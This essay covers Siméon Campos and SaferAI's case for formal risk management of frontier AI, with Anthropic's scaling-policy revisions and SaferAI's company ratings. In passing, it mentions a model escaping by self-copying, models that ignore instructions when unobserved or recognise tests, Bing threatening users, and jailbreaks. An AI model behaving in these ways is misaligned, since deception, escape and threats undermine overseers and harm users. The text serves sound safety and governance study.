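# Siméon Campos, SaferAI and the case for formal risk management of frontier AI

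## Campos's 2023 critique of responsible scaling policies

Siméon Campos founded SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on risk management for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. SaferAI's staff believe that developers of these models should follow the nuclear and aviation industries in setting a limit on the risk they may impose on other people, estimating that risk, and showing that it stays below the limit. Campos argued for this in October 2023, in a long post attacking the voluntary safety policies that AI companies had just begun to publish. Supporters of those policies replied, and some of each side's predictions can now be checked against later events.

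Campos spent a year on a language-model start-up in 2021, according to the Foresight Institute's *2024 Fellow Simeon Campos*, and co-founded EffiSciences, a nonprofit that has trained hundreds of French students in AI safety. SaferAI followed in 2023. Its staff research ways to estimate AI risk, rate AI companies on their risk management, advise governments and help to write technical standards. Adam Gleave, a funder on the charitable grants platform Manifund, gave SaferAI most of his remaining grant budget. He called it a reputable source on AI risk management, but warned that fast growth under inexperienced leadership would strain the organisation.

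Campos no longer appears to run SaferAI. A conference profile from Singapore, SCAI's *Siméon CAMPOS* (2025), listed him as chief executive in April 2025, and he still spoke of running SaferAI in a talk published that August, *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025). An undated OECD profile, *Siméon Campos*, gives his role as founder and board member. If that profile is the latest of the three, he stepped back some time after August 2025.

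### How a responsible scaling policy works

A responsible scaling policy, or RSP, is a voluntary company policy that ties stronger safeguards, or a pause, to dangerous capabilities found in the company's models. ARC Evals, a testing group now called METR, worked out the general framework in 2023, and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first RSP that September. One of the people who developed the idea with METR recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the aim was to create "forcing functions": if, under a company's own policy, a model with a certain capability is unsafe to train without a certain safeguard, the company has a reason to build that safeguard quickly.

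Anthropic divided its policy into tiers called AI Safety Levels. ASL-3 is the tier for models that could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping people make biological weapons. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, each level in the original version came with required safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic had promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment", and Campos pointed out that this wording would let a company delay a release while continuing to train larger models internally.

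### The yardstick: six steps

In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, Campos, writing under his forum name simeon_c (2023), evaluated these policies against the six-step procedure that most dangerous industries follow in some form.

1. Set a tolerance. The organisation decides in advance how likely a harm of a given severity may be. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for instance, requires reactor designs with a theoretical core-damage frequency of no more than one in 10,000 years. For AI, Campos offers as an illustration a 1% chance of killing more than 1% of people.
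2. Identify the risks. Staff search systematically for what could go wrong, so that the list comes as close to complete as they can make it.
3. Assess each risk. They estimate its likelihood and severity, with expert forecasts where data are thin, and compare the result with the tolerance. Giving an AI system a coding terminal, internet access or the power to start other AI systems changes the estimate a great deal.
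4. Treat the risks until every estimate falls within the tolerance. The options include more oversight, a narrower range of uses, a better safety culture and a better understanding of the system. A large change to the system means another assessment.
5. Monitor. Staff check that the estimates still hold and that nothing major has escaped them. Campos puts dangerous-capability tests here, whereas an RSP makes them the centre of the whole scheme.
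6. Report. The organisation tells the people exposed to the risk how large it is and what it is doing about it.

Under this procedure, ignorance counts against the developer. Engineers can argue that a nuclear plant has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a large-scale catastrophe because they know how reactors work and how they fail. Nobody could make that argument for GPT-5, then OpenAI's expected next model. Campos anticipates the objection that people who allege danger should provide the evidence. He cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users after months of testing, and the fact that no company could stop jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model past its safeguards. These failures were small, but he compares them to the seal damage on space shuttle flights before Challenger, which Richard Feynman considered a warning even though those flights returned safely. If anything,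 the comparison understates the problem with AI, because the shuttle's engineers could check the damage against a design specification and AI developers have no equivalent.

Campos then compared the five elements of the ARC Evals framework with ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general risk-management standard. He considered protections and evaluation together.

| RSP element | Nearest part of ISO 31000 | What Campos finds missing |
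|---|---|---|
| Limits: capabilities that would make further scaling unsafe | Risk criteria: how much risk the organisation may take, with a definition of likelihood and consequence | A stated likelihood, and so an argument that a model which passes the tests is safe |
| Protections and evaluation: safeguards, and tests for early warning signs | Risk analysis and evaluation: scenarios, uncertainties, controls and their effectiveness | A systematic search for risks, including those from capabilities in combination |
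| Response: readiness to pause until protections improve | Treatment plans, with options that run from abandoning the activity to knowingly keeping the risk | A threshold for judging when protections are enough |
| Accountability: outside checks and orderly changes to the policy | Monitoring, review and reporting | Less; but Anthropic planned to report after deployment, when the public had already borne much of the risk |

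Campos does not present ISO 31000 as good enough. He reports that most people who write European standards consider the ISO texts weak, and that risk managers from fields such as medical devices consider them extremely weak. Their weakness makes it more embarrassing for RSPs to fall short of them, but it also limits what the comparison can prove. ISO 31000 lets each organisation choose its own criteria, so a company could comply fully while accepting a reckless level of risk. The critique therefore depends mainly on the number in step one and on who sets it.

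### Where he thinks the policies fail

Campos's main complaint was that RSPs contained no threshold stated as a likelihood. His best example came from Anthropic's 2023 policy, in which the company dismissed the danger of an ASL-3 model escaping by copying itself because it was "unlikely" to be able to persist in the real world and "unlikely" to get past even simple security. Campos asked whether this meant 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, which the policy did not specify. He doubted that Anthropic's staff could demonstrate the lowest figure, and found the other two alarming. These figures imply very different risks. If ten models each had the same independent chance of escape, the chance that at least one got out would be about 65% at 1 in 10, just under 10% at 1 in 100, and about 1% at 1 in 1,000.

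The vagueness also protects the company afterwards, because if a developer calls an event unlikely and it happens, outsiders cannot tell bad risk management from bad luck. Thresholds that look precise have the same problem. ARC Evals proposed treating a model as dangerous once it made most people with a life-sciences degree about as able to develop a bioweapon as specialists with doctorates. Campos asks whether it would be acceptable if only 10% gained that ability, a question that cannot be answered without a stated level of risk.

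He also objects that companies speak of scaling responsibly without any procedure for finding the risks they have not thought of. He cites the nuclear accidents at Fukushima, where everything went wrong at once, and Chernobyl, where engineers had not believed the accident possible. His most quoted figures appear in this part of the post. He had asked some forecasters and AI safety researchers around him for the annual probability that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, given the methods then available for measuring capabilities. Several answers were above 1%, ranging up to 5%.

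This was an informal poll, and Campos gives neither the sample size nor the wording of the question. The people around a safety campaigner are also not a random sample, so the figures show little more than that some informed people were seriously worried. Anthropic now runs models under ASL-3 protections and no catastrophe has occurred, but this does not refute the figures. If the true risk were 3% a year, there would still be a 94% chance of two years without a catastrophe.

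Finally, Campos criticizes what he calls the white knight clause. ARC Evals had suggested that a company might go on building a dangerous system if it believed that less careful rivals would otherwise get there first. The company would have to justify the decision to its board, its employees and state authorities. Campos thinks the clause voids the commitment, because every company can invoke it. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind would each say that solving the safety problem requires being at the frontier, and Meta and Mistral would say that they prevent a concentration of power. He adds that a government alert enough to object to a company's justification would have made the clause unnecessary. He credits Anthropic with adopting only a weakened form of it.

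### What he wanted instead

Campos praised the capability tests, threat models, safety margins and Anthropic's list of protective measures, and wanted to move them into an existing risk-management framework. He proposed that companies rename their existing policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments", since "responsible scaling" implies that the scaling is safe before anyone has tested whether it is. Each policy should open with a disclaimer that these are unilateral promises made in a race, that the company cannot show them to be sufficient, and that governments should not adopt them as policy. A second document should set out what would be sufficient. He also suggested that companies pledge to accept those stronger measures if all other large developers did so with reliable enforcement.

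Campos's most practical proposal was a test of ASL-3. An independent body would select a panel of risk managers, forecasters and AI risk experts who had no conflicts of interest and represented the range of views. The panel would estimate the annual chance that China, Russia, North Korea, Saudi Arabia or Iran steals an ASL-3 model, and then the chance that the stolen model is leaked or used to build bioweapons or mount large cyberattacks. It would also estimate the annual risk of catastrophic misuse, and the chance of a catastrophic accident before the tests for the next level gave any warning. Campos wanted the method made public, but he accepted that the theft estimates might have to stay private. In a reply to a critic, he guessed that five people could produce a solid first version of his whole scheme in six months.

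Several readers doubted that anyone could produce such numbers honestly. One argued that a wrong figure does more harm than a vague statement, because it suggests that somebody knows how to measure the risk. Campos conceded much of this. He expected the first estimates to be overconfident, as he believed early nuclear estimates had been, and wanted engineers to check them against worked scenarios and analyses that use no probabilities. He also accepted that experts could establish only a lower bound on the risk at the time. But forecasters who admit they don't understand a system have to give a wide range, and he thought readers would see from that range how little the forecasters knew, which they could not tell from the word "unlikely".

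Campos acknowledged that the result of a real assessment would probably be "stop", at least for much larger general-purpose language models connected to tools, so he did not expect companies to agree to one. This weakens his proposal as a compromise, because he presents standard risk management as a modest request that everyone can support, yet by his own reckoning it would have halted the companies' main business.

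### The replies from Hubinger and Christiano

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied in a comment under Campos's post within hours. He found the post frustrating because he agreed with most of it. He too thought current RSPs were insufficient, and he believed nobody claimed otherwise. He thought their effect on law was what mattered, and argued that writing RSPs into policy early "makes it easier not harder to get even better future regulations enacted". He expected new opportunities to legislate to keep appearing in quick succession as AI grew in economic importance. Hubinger thought Campos could deny this only if Campos expected AI to advance too fast for governments to get a second chance.

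Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center had housed ARC Evals, made a separate case in *Thoughts on Responsible Scaling Policies and Regulation*. He thought that even a preliminary policy like Anthropic's reduced risk by creating urgency around key protections and by making a pause more likely if those protections came too slowly. But he did not regard voluntary policies as a substitute for regulation, and he explained in the comments that when he spoke of cutting risk tenfold, he was assuming international coordination to regulate AI. One reader objected that the promised benefits were those of "very good" RSPs, a phrase nobody had defined. Campos similarly charged that defenders answered criticism of the actual policies by pointing to ideal ones.

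Campos and Hubinger disagreed mainly about whether responsible scaling policies would improve quickly. Campos asked for one example, from any industry, of a framework that had improved substantially within five years without a disaster to prompt it, and he knew of none. Aviation and nuclear safety had improved over decades, in response to accidents. European standards bodies do not by default update a standard more often than every five years. Europe's cookie banners, which in his words suck for everyone, were still there seven years after the privacy law that he blamed for them. He believed policymakers seldom revisit a rule that looks good enough.

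### What became of the commitments

Anthropic's revisions are the closest available test, although the five years do not end until October 2028. The early changes were mixed. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from dangerous capabilities, which put the burden of proof where Campos wanted it. The same revision lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six and removed a numerical safety buffer. Anthropic said its techniques could not support confident predictions about the buffer and admitted that one set of its evaluations had not been designed to establish it. In March 2025 it withdrew a promise to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below.

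On 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Its main reason was a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on all developers together, so if one pauses while others continue with weaker safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and influence events. It added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It also gave the technical reason that fixed lists of controls for future models had proved too rigid.

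Two obligations to delay remain, and both depend on competitors. The first applies when Anthropic is close to having a model that could double the pace of AI progress and has clear evidence that no rival will soon match it. The second applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither applies in a close race against careless rivals. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this does not commit it to pausing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accused the company of breaking promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

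Campos was right on this point, and sooner than he might have expected. The argument he called the white knight clause began as an exception, and Anthropic has made it the organising principle of its policy. The change also removes one of Christiano's two mechanisms, the higher chance of a pause. The other, urgency, survives in a published roadmap of safety goals. Campos's complaint about vague words still applies. Anthropic now recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for each dangerous capability that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely, but it does not quantify "significantly".

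Yet parts of version 3.0 resemble the remedies he proposed. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take alone from those the whole industry would have to take to keep risk low. It says openly that it cannot promise the industry-wide measures, and that the best way to implement them is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. The duty to match rivals that have strong safeguards is similar to his conditional pledge. Stricter reporting rules also require Anthropic to publish an assessment of overall risk every three to six months. If the risk already posed by rivals' models plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the assessment. Anthropic had issued four further versions by July 2026, one of which gave the trust the power to request outside review.

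Hubinger's forecast about legislation has also held up well. GovAI counts company frameworks of this kind among the foundations of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. This is evidence that the frameworks influenced lawmakers, but it doesn't show whether a better model would have led to stronger laws. A later remark by Campos is in tension with his five-year rule. In a talk in August 2025, less than two years after the post, he said that the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that AI companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act, had "largely improved upon" SaferAI's own framework. No disaster had forced the improvement, but it did come through a public authority, and Campos had written in 2023 that he did not expect companies to adopt ambitious policies without government intervention.

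## How developers would show that risk is acceptable

In his 2023 critique, Campos asked companies to state how much risk they would accept, but he said less about what evidence would show that a company had kept to its limit. He and five co-authors took this up the following year in *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024), arguing that anyone building high-risk AI should first have to show that the risk stays below a set threshold. Today, a company can usually go ahead if testers look for danger and find none. Under affirmative safety that would not be enough, because the testers may have missed something.

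A regulator would choose the categories of risk and set a threshold for each. The paper's illustrative thresholds are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for widespread loss of control, 1 in 10,000 for a large rise in discrimination, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. None of these has a time period. For a company that releases several models a year, a 1 in 100,000 chance per model is a looser limit than the same chance per year, so a regulator would have to specify which applies before anyone could comply.

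The developer's technical evidence could come from a model's behaviour, its internal workings or its training. To test behaviour, the authors suggest "sandwiching" experiments, in which a novice helps to train a model and an expert then checks whether it has learned the task or has only learned to give answers that look right to a novice. These experiments matter because people may soon have to supervise models that know more than they do.

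Good behaviour proves little, however, if a model can recognise a test. The authors therefore proposed a harder test, in which a developer is given 100 models that produce identical answers. An unknown number of them have learned to ignore instructions when nobody is watching, and the developer must identify those from their internal workings alone. The authors conceded that interpretability, the study of those workings, had not yet produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. Formal proofs about how a model will behave were also rare for frontier systems.

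Operational evidence was easier to obtain. A developer could show that its models would be hard to steal, and that it had a plan for alerting officials and shutting a model down in an emergency. Inspectors could assess its safety culture as they do at nuclear plants, by watching procedures, interviewing staff and reviewing past decisions. But good security and a healthy safety culture can't by themselves establish that a risk is below 1 in 100,000.

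### The 2025 framework

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), Campos, Papadatos and colleagues at SaferAI turned the principle into a working procedure with four parts: risk identification, analysis and evaluation, treatment, and governance. SaferAI also rates companies against criteria based on this work.

To identify risks, a developer starts from published lists and drops an item only if scientists agree that it is negligible or does not apply. Experts then do open-ended red teaming, probing the model for hazards without a prescribed list. For example, a model that can take in very long documents might help with a biological weapon by using material that a user pastes in, so an assessment of what it learned in training would miss the danger. The developer then builds risk models, which are step-by-step accounts of how an AI model could lead to harm, with an estimate for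 each step. Nuclear engineers do this with event trees, which run forward from a first mishap, and fault trees, which work backward from a failure to its causes.

Analysis and evaluation begins with a risk tolerance, as Campos's six steps did in 2023. The authors prefer to put numbers on both probability and severity, such as less than a given chance per year of a given sum in economic damage. Where severity is hard to measure, the developer can describe a scenario in words and put a number only on its probability. Their example is a chance of at most 10% a year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. Both methods require a numerical probability, which rules out the word "unlikely" that Campos had objected to in Anthropic's policy.

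The authors want regulators to set the tolerance, because deciding how much risk society will accept requires democratic legitimacy. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours, or once in 114,155 years of continuous flight by a single plane. No regulator has set a tolerance for AI, so under the framework developers would publish their own in the meantime, consult the public about it and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. A company could still choose a reckless tolerance, but outsiders would be able to see it.

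Campos and colleagues add that developers already have a risk tolerance, whether or not they state one. A company that decides how capable a model may become before it needs stronger safeguards, and how strong those must be, has accepted whatever risk remains. Suppose two reviewers agree on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, and both put the remaining chance of disaster at 5%. If one finds this acceptable and the other does not, more capability tests won't settle their disagreement. A company can accept a risk it has never estimated, so I would not read this argument as proof that companies secretly know how much risk they are accepting.

 

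Treatment means putting safeguards in place. Containment measures control who can access the model, for example by isolating the computers that store it. Deployment measures, such as filters on requests and checks on customers' identities, limit what users can do with it. If the developer can't bring the safeguards up to the required level, it must pause development.

Governance determines who makes these decisions and who checks them. Each risk has an owner in senior management. A chief risk officer advises and challenges those managers but owns no risks, and so has no deadline of their own to protect. The board oversees management, and internal auditors report to a board committee instead of to the people they audit. The framework also calls for anonymous channels for staff to report problems, and for public disclosure of risks to society as well as risks to the company.

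### Turning a tolerance into safeguards

Engineers can't base daily decisions on a tolerance of 1% a year alone, so under the framework the developer translates it into two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a proxy for the level of risk, such as a score on a dangerous-capability test. A key control indicator (KCI) is a proxy for how well a safeguard works, such as the share of harmful requests it blocks. The developer sets them in pairs, so that if the model reaches a given KRI threshold, the safeguards must meet a given KCI threshold.

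The risk model supplies the link. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that the tolerance is a 1% chance per year of a certain catastrophe, and that attackers make 20 independent attempts a year with the model's help. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and safeguards stop a share *s* of the attempts that would have succeeded, then:

annual risk = 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *s*))²⁰

With *p* at 0.5% and no safeguards, the annual risk is about 9.5%. To bring it down to 1%, the safeguards have to stop about 90% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. If a stronger model doubles *p* to 1%, they have to stop about 95%.

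| Chance of success per attempt | Annual risk without safeguards | Share of successes that safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Just under 1% | None |
| 0.5% | 9.5% | 90% |
| 1% | 18% | 95% |
| 5% | 64% | 99% |

Here the KRI is the test score that experts associate with each value of *p*, and the KCI is the share of successes that safeguards stop. Once the developer fixes any two of the tolerance, the capability and the safeguards, the risk model determines the third. A developer with a 1% tolerance and safeguards that stop 90% of successes can't release a model that pushes *p* above 0.5%. If it releases the stronger model with the same safeguards, it has in effect chosen a tolerance of about 2%. Campos and colleagues note that developers have few safeguards against the gravest risks, so capability is usually the quantity they can vary, and in practice the tolerance often caps it.

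The paper also describes the tolerance as a budget that a developer divides among risks. If half of the 1% covers another danger, the safeguards in the example must stop about 95% of successes even for the weaker model.

The hard part is finding *p*. The framework suggests a Delphi survey, in which experts give anonymous estimates, see a summary of one another's reasoning and then revise. They might estimate which cybersecurity task a model would have to solve to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points. Scores on a benchmark built from such tasks would correspond to levels of real-world risk. In the framework's fictional example of a finished pair, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, would need a specified level of protection against theft to keep the annual chance of $500 million in damage below 1%.

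### Before the final training run, and after it

A developer can do most of this work before the final training run, including building the risk models, setting the tolerance and choosing the KRI and KCI thresholds. It can also predict which thresholds the model will cross by using scaling laws, the regularities that relate a model's performance to its size and computing power. Starting early leaves time for slow tasks such as securing the computers, and lets staff make the difficult decisions before they are under pressure from a release date. The developer can't measure the KRIs or search for surprises until training begins. Both continue after release, when users may find ways to get more out of the model and records of real incidents become available.

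Early on, a developer can argue that its model is too weak to cause the harm in question. Once tests show that the model could cause the harm, the developer needs evidence that it won't. The framework uses the term "assurance processes" for the methods of producing this evidence. They matter most where the danger comes from the model's own behaviour, since filtering users' requests does little about a model that pursues harmful aims by itself. One possible key control indicator (KCI) is the share of a model's components whose function researchers can identify with a given accuracy. The authors acknowledged that, as of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated an assurance process that gave strong guarantees for large language models. They asked developers for a credible plan to create one, which is much less than evidence that a model won't cause harm.

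### Whether the numbers can be trusted

Nobody can check the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe against experience. A developer would need about 300,000 years without a catastrophe to show from its record alone, with 95% confidence, that the risk was below 1 in 100,000 a year. It therefore has to rely on models and expert judgement, and Campos and colleagues admit that developers cannot rigorously demonstrate with current methods that a KCI threshold keeps risk below the tolerance.

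*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a later SaferAI paper that Campos also co-wrote, defends the use of numbers without claiming that they are more accurate than words. Touzet and colleagues argue that numbers let people compare scenarios, find the steps where AI helps an attacker most and state how uncertain they are. Like some readers of Campos's 2023 post, they worry that people give precise-looking figures too much weight. They add that convenient assumptions can hide danger. For instance, attackers learn from their failures, so a model that treats each attempt as independent, as the worked example above does, will understate the chance of an eventual breach.

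The paper's history of other industries partly supports both sides. American nuclear engineers produced the first large probabilistic study of reactor accidents in 1975. The method spread after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, a chain of equipment failures and human errors of the kind older methods had struggled to predict. But SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight, requires evidence from observation, measurement or tests for certification. It does not accept probabilistic estimates, because nobody can verify them. Submarine engineers do estimate probabilities for new technology, such as the fire risk from lithium-ion batteries, and use the results to improve the design. AI is also a new technology, which suggests that estimates can already guide the choice of safeguards but are a weak basis for a licence.

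SaferAI's own attempt to quantify risk, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The team calculated the expected damage per year from each by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. They estimated these factors first for attackers without AI, and then for attackers whose AI could solve progressively harder benchmark tasks. Nine cybersecurity experts made the estimates for attackers with AI in one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. For the other eight scenarios, the team used language models to simulate experts.

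In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 raised the expected damage. In the other two it appeared to lower it, partly because the language models gave narrower ranges than the original estimates and so left out some of the most expensive outcomes. Where the team could compare the language models with human experts, their probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so if three factors are each 70% too low, the result is too low by a factor of about 37. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were in places more than ten times the language models'.

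The human experts had trouble too. One gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because they overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They hope publishing the figures will show experts precisely where they disagree. This is useful, but a tenfold disagreement about *p* is as large as the gap between the first two rows of the table above, where one developer needs no safeguards and the other has to stop 90% of successes.

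Cybercrime is also one of the easier cases. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper on using language models as expert panels, describes quantitative modelling of AI risk as an emerging field in which cyberattacks are among the most developed areas. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers from more than a dozen institutions, including Papadatos, has since catalogued what remains unsolved, deliberately without proposing solutions. It sorts the problems into those where scientists disagree, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where everyone agrees on what to do but companies don't do it well. It finds that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, especially since a model's abilities depend on the prompts and tools people give it, and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios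 systematically.

### Whether the burden of proof amounts to a ban

Critics of affirmative safety object that nobody knows how to prove a frontier model safe, so a rule that demands proof would ban such models. If officials applied the rule loosely, they might get thousands of pages of paperwork that only large companies could produce, or proof of a narrow property that has little to do with catastrophe.

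Part of the answer is that Wasil and colleagues ask for evidence that risk is below a threshold, not for certainty, and only for high-risk systems. A developer whose model lacks dangerous abilities could meet the standard with good tests. For a model that has them, the critics are largely right, at least until assurance processes exist. Wasil and colleagues accept this, and they endorse a principle from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that development should stop where catastrophic risks are present, until developers can manage them. The rule would therefore halt some projects, and how many would depend on the threshold. Too strict a threshold also does harm, as when a drug regulator holds back a useful medicine.

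Touzet and colleagues go further, arguing that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that developers should have to provide deterministic proof that they cannot occur. They consider this normal in other industries, but it is stricter than the practice they describe. Nuclear regulators require a plant to survive a fixed list of severe accidents, and aviation authorities require a plane to climb safely after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off. Neither test shows that the chance of disaster is zero. Touzet and colleagues also explain that nobody can currently supply such proof for AI, because developers can't list everything a general-purpose model might do and models find ways around rules. Applying their requirement to the gravest risks today would therefore ban any model that might pose them. They call for urgent research into AI systems whose safety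 people can verify.

### Safety cases

Some developers have begun to take on part of the burden of proof by writing safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Touzet and colleagues see it as a complement to a risk model. Someone writing a safety case looks for the smallest set of evidence that supports a conclusion of safety, whereas a risk modeller tries to trace the ways in which things could go wrong. Looking for supporting evidence makes it easy to overlook evidence against the conclusion, a criticism they take from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Long arguments are also fragile. If a case depends on ten independent claims, each 99% certain, the chance that all ten hold is only about 90%. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that risk models have a similar weakness, but the results of those models can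 serve as evidence in a safety case.

OpenAI has started moving towards the idea. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a frontier run could continue with reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards desired behaviour. The company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and said that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds complexity. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage of a model's life: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use the model, and protection against misuse after release. Requiring documentation before training can continue would put the burden of proof on the developer, as affirmative safety requires. A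 company cannot by itself adopt the other half of that proposal, a threshold set by a regulator.

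## How SaferAI rates AI companies

SaferAI has scored AI companies on their risk management since October 2024. Campos told TIME that the ratings were meant to "fill a hole" until governments made their own assessments (Chow, 2024, *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*). The current scores come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which rated twelve companies. The study was first published in December 2025 and revised in 2026. Campos and his five co-authors wrote it as SaferAI staff or associates.

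### What SaferAI scores

The twelve companies all published a safety framework after promising one at the AI Seoul Summit, an intergovernmental meeting in May 2024. Six others, including the French company Mistral, made the same promise but had not published one. SaferAI scores only the framework, not research papers or the reports that come with new models, because those may describe something a company did once and doesn't plan to repeat.

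The study has 65 criteria in four dimensions, which match the four parts of SaferAI's framework: risk identification, analysis and evaluation, treatment, and governance. Each dimension makes up a quarter of the total score. A company can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion, and firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One criterion covers how often a company tests its models. Anthropic got 100% because it tied its tests both to fixed periods and to increases in computing power. Microsoft got 75% for testing every six months, with no link to computing power, and Google DeepMind got 10%. After weighting, the 90-point gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind on this criterion amounts to about one point in the overall score.

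One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed everything for consistency. For each of the 780 scores, the researchers published the relevant quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement, so a company can see exactly where it disagrees. But the reviewers started from existing scores, so their agreement does not show that someone scoring independently would have reached the same ones. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) isn't always sharp.

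SaferAI also grades companies against an ideal that its own staff wrote. Stelling and colleagues call the criteria aspirational and expect low scores from a young industry. A score of 18% therefore means that a company's framework falls far short of what SaferAI wants. The score doesn't measure how dangerous the company's models are. Readers who doubt that developers can quantify catastrophic risk would also have reason to discount much of the second dimension.

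### The scores since 2024

In the first round, SaferAI looked at everything six companies had published. Anthropic came first with 2.2 out of 5, which counted as "moderate". Campos explained that Elon Musk's xAI got zero because it had published almost nothing about risk management. No company came close to "strong", which SaferAI defined in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* as more than 4 out of 5. For the second round, in July 2025, SaferAI switched to rating safety frameworks against the 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

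| Company | October 2024 | July 2025 | Current study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Moderate (2.2 out of 5, or 44%) | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | Weak | 33% | 33% |
| Meta | Very weak (14%) | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Weak | 20% | 20% |
| xAI | Very weak (0%) | 18% | 16% |

The first column isn't comparable with the other two. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower in July 2025 than in October 2024, and SaferAI's researchers told TIME that some of the differences were due to their more detailed method. Anthropic had also changed its policy days before releasing its Claude 4 models, dropping a commitment to protect models of that calibre against certain insider threats. Campos called this "very bad process".

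Campos said that Google does some good safety research but scored low because its policies contain few solid commitments. He also called its release of the Gemini 2.5 model without safety information an "egregious failure", although a score for frameworks alone does not capture such conduct. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the ratings left out some of the company's safety efforts. SaferAI does leave these out, intentionally, so Google's 20% reflects what the company has promised and is a poor guide to how much safety work it does.

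The current study adds seven companies. The highest-scoring of these is G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, at 24%, and the lowest is Cohere at 8%. The median of all twelve is 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found among its peers on every criterion would score 54%. (Stelling and colleagues give 51% in their abstract, apparently because they used OpenAI's 28% for risk analysis and evaluation, where the combined best practices would earn 39%.)

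The overall scores of the original five companies have barely moved since July 2025, but SaferAI has made some large changes to how it marks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did not revise their frameworks during the assessment, yet Anthropic's score for risk analysis and evaluation fell from 26% to 21%, OpenAI's from 34% to 28% and Meta's from 36% to 27%. SaferAI had reworded several criteria in the meantime, so that a company now had to set thresholds for "all risks" rather than "most". It had also cut the criteria on searching for unknown risks from five to two. Stelling and colleagues write that they keep their method fixed so that outsiders can track progress, but they have not kept it fixed since July 2025. A change of a few points between these two rounds is therefore weak evidence that a company got better or worse.

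### How xAI beat Anthropic on risk tolerance

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published SaferAI's detailed July 2025 scores online as indicators for its own index of AI companies. In one of the score sheets, *Risk Analysis and Evaluation*, xAI got 57% for setting a risk tolerance and Anthropic got 7%, even though Anthropic's overall score was almost twice xAI's.

These figures are based on five criteria. The first three carry equal weight and together make up 80% of the score for setting a tolerance. The other two make up the remaining 20%.

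| Criterion | xAI, July 2025 | Anthropic, July 2025 | xAI, current | Anthropic, current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defines a tolerance, at least in words | 90% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Gives a probability for each scenario | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gives both probability and severity in numbers | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Consults the public or regulators | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Justifies departures from other industries' norms | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
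| **Setting a tolerance** | **57%** | **7%** | **13%** | **7%** |

For xAI in July 2025, the average of 90, 75 and 50 is about 72, and 80% of that is 57. For Anthropic, the average of 25, 0 and 0 is about 8, and 80% of that is 7.

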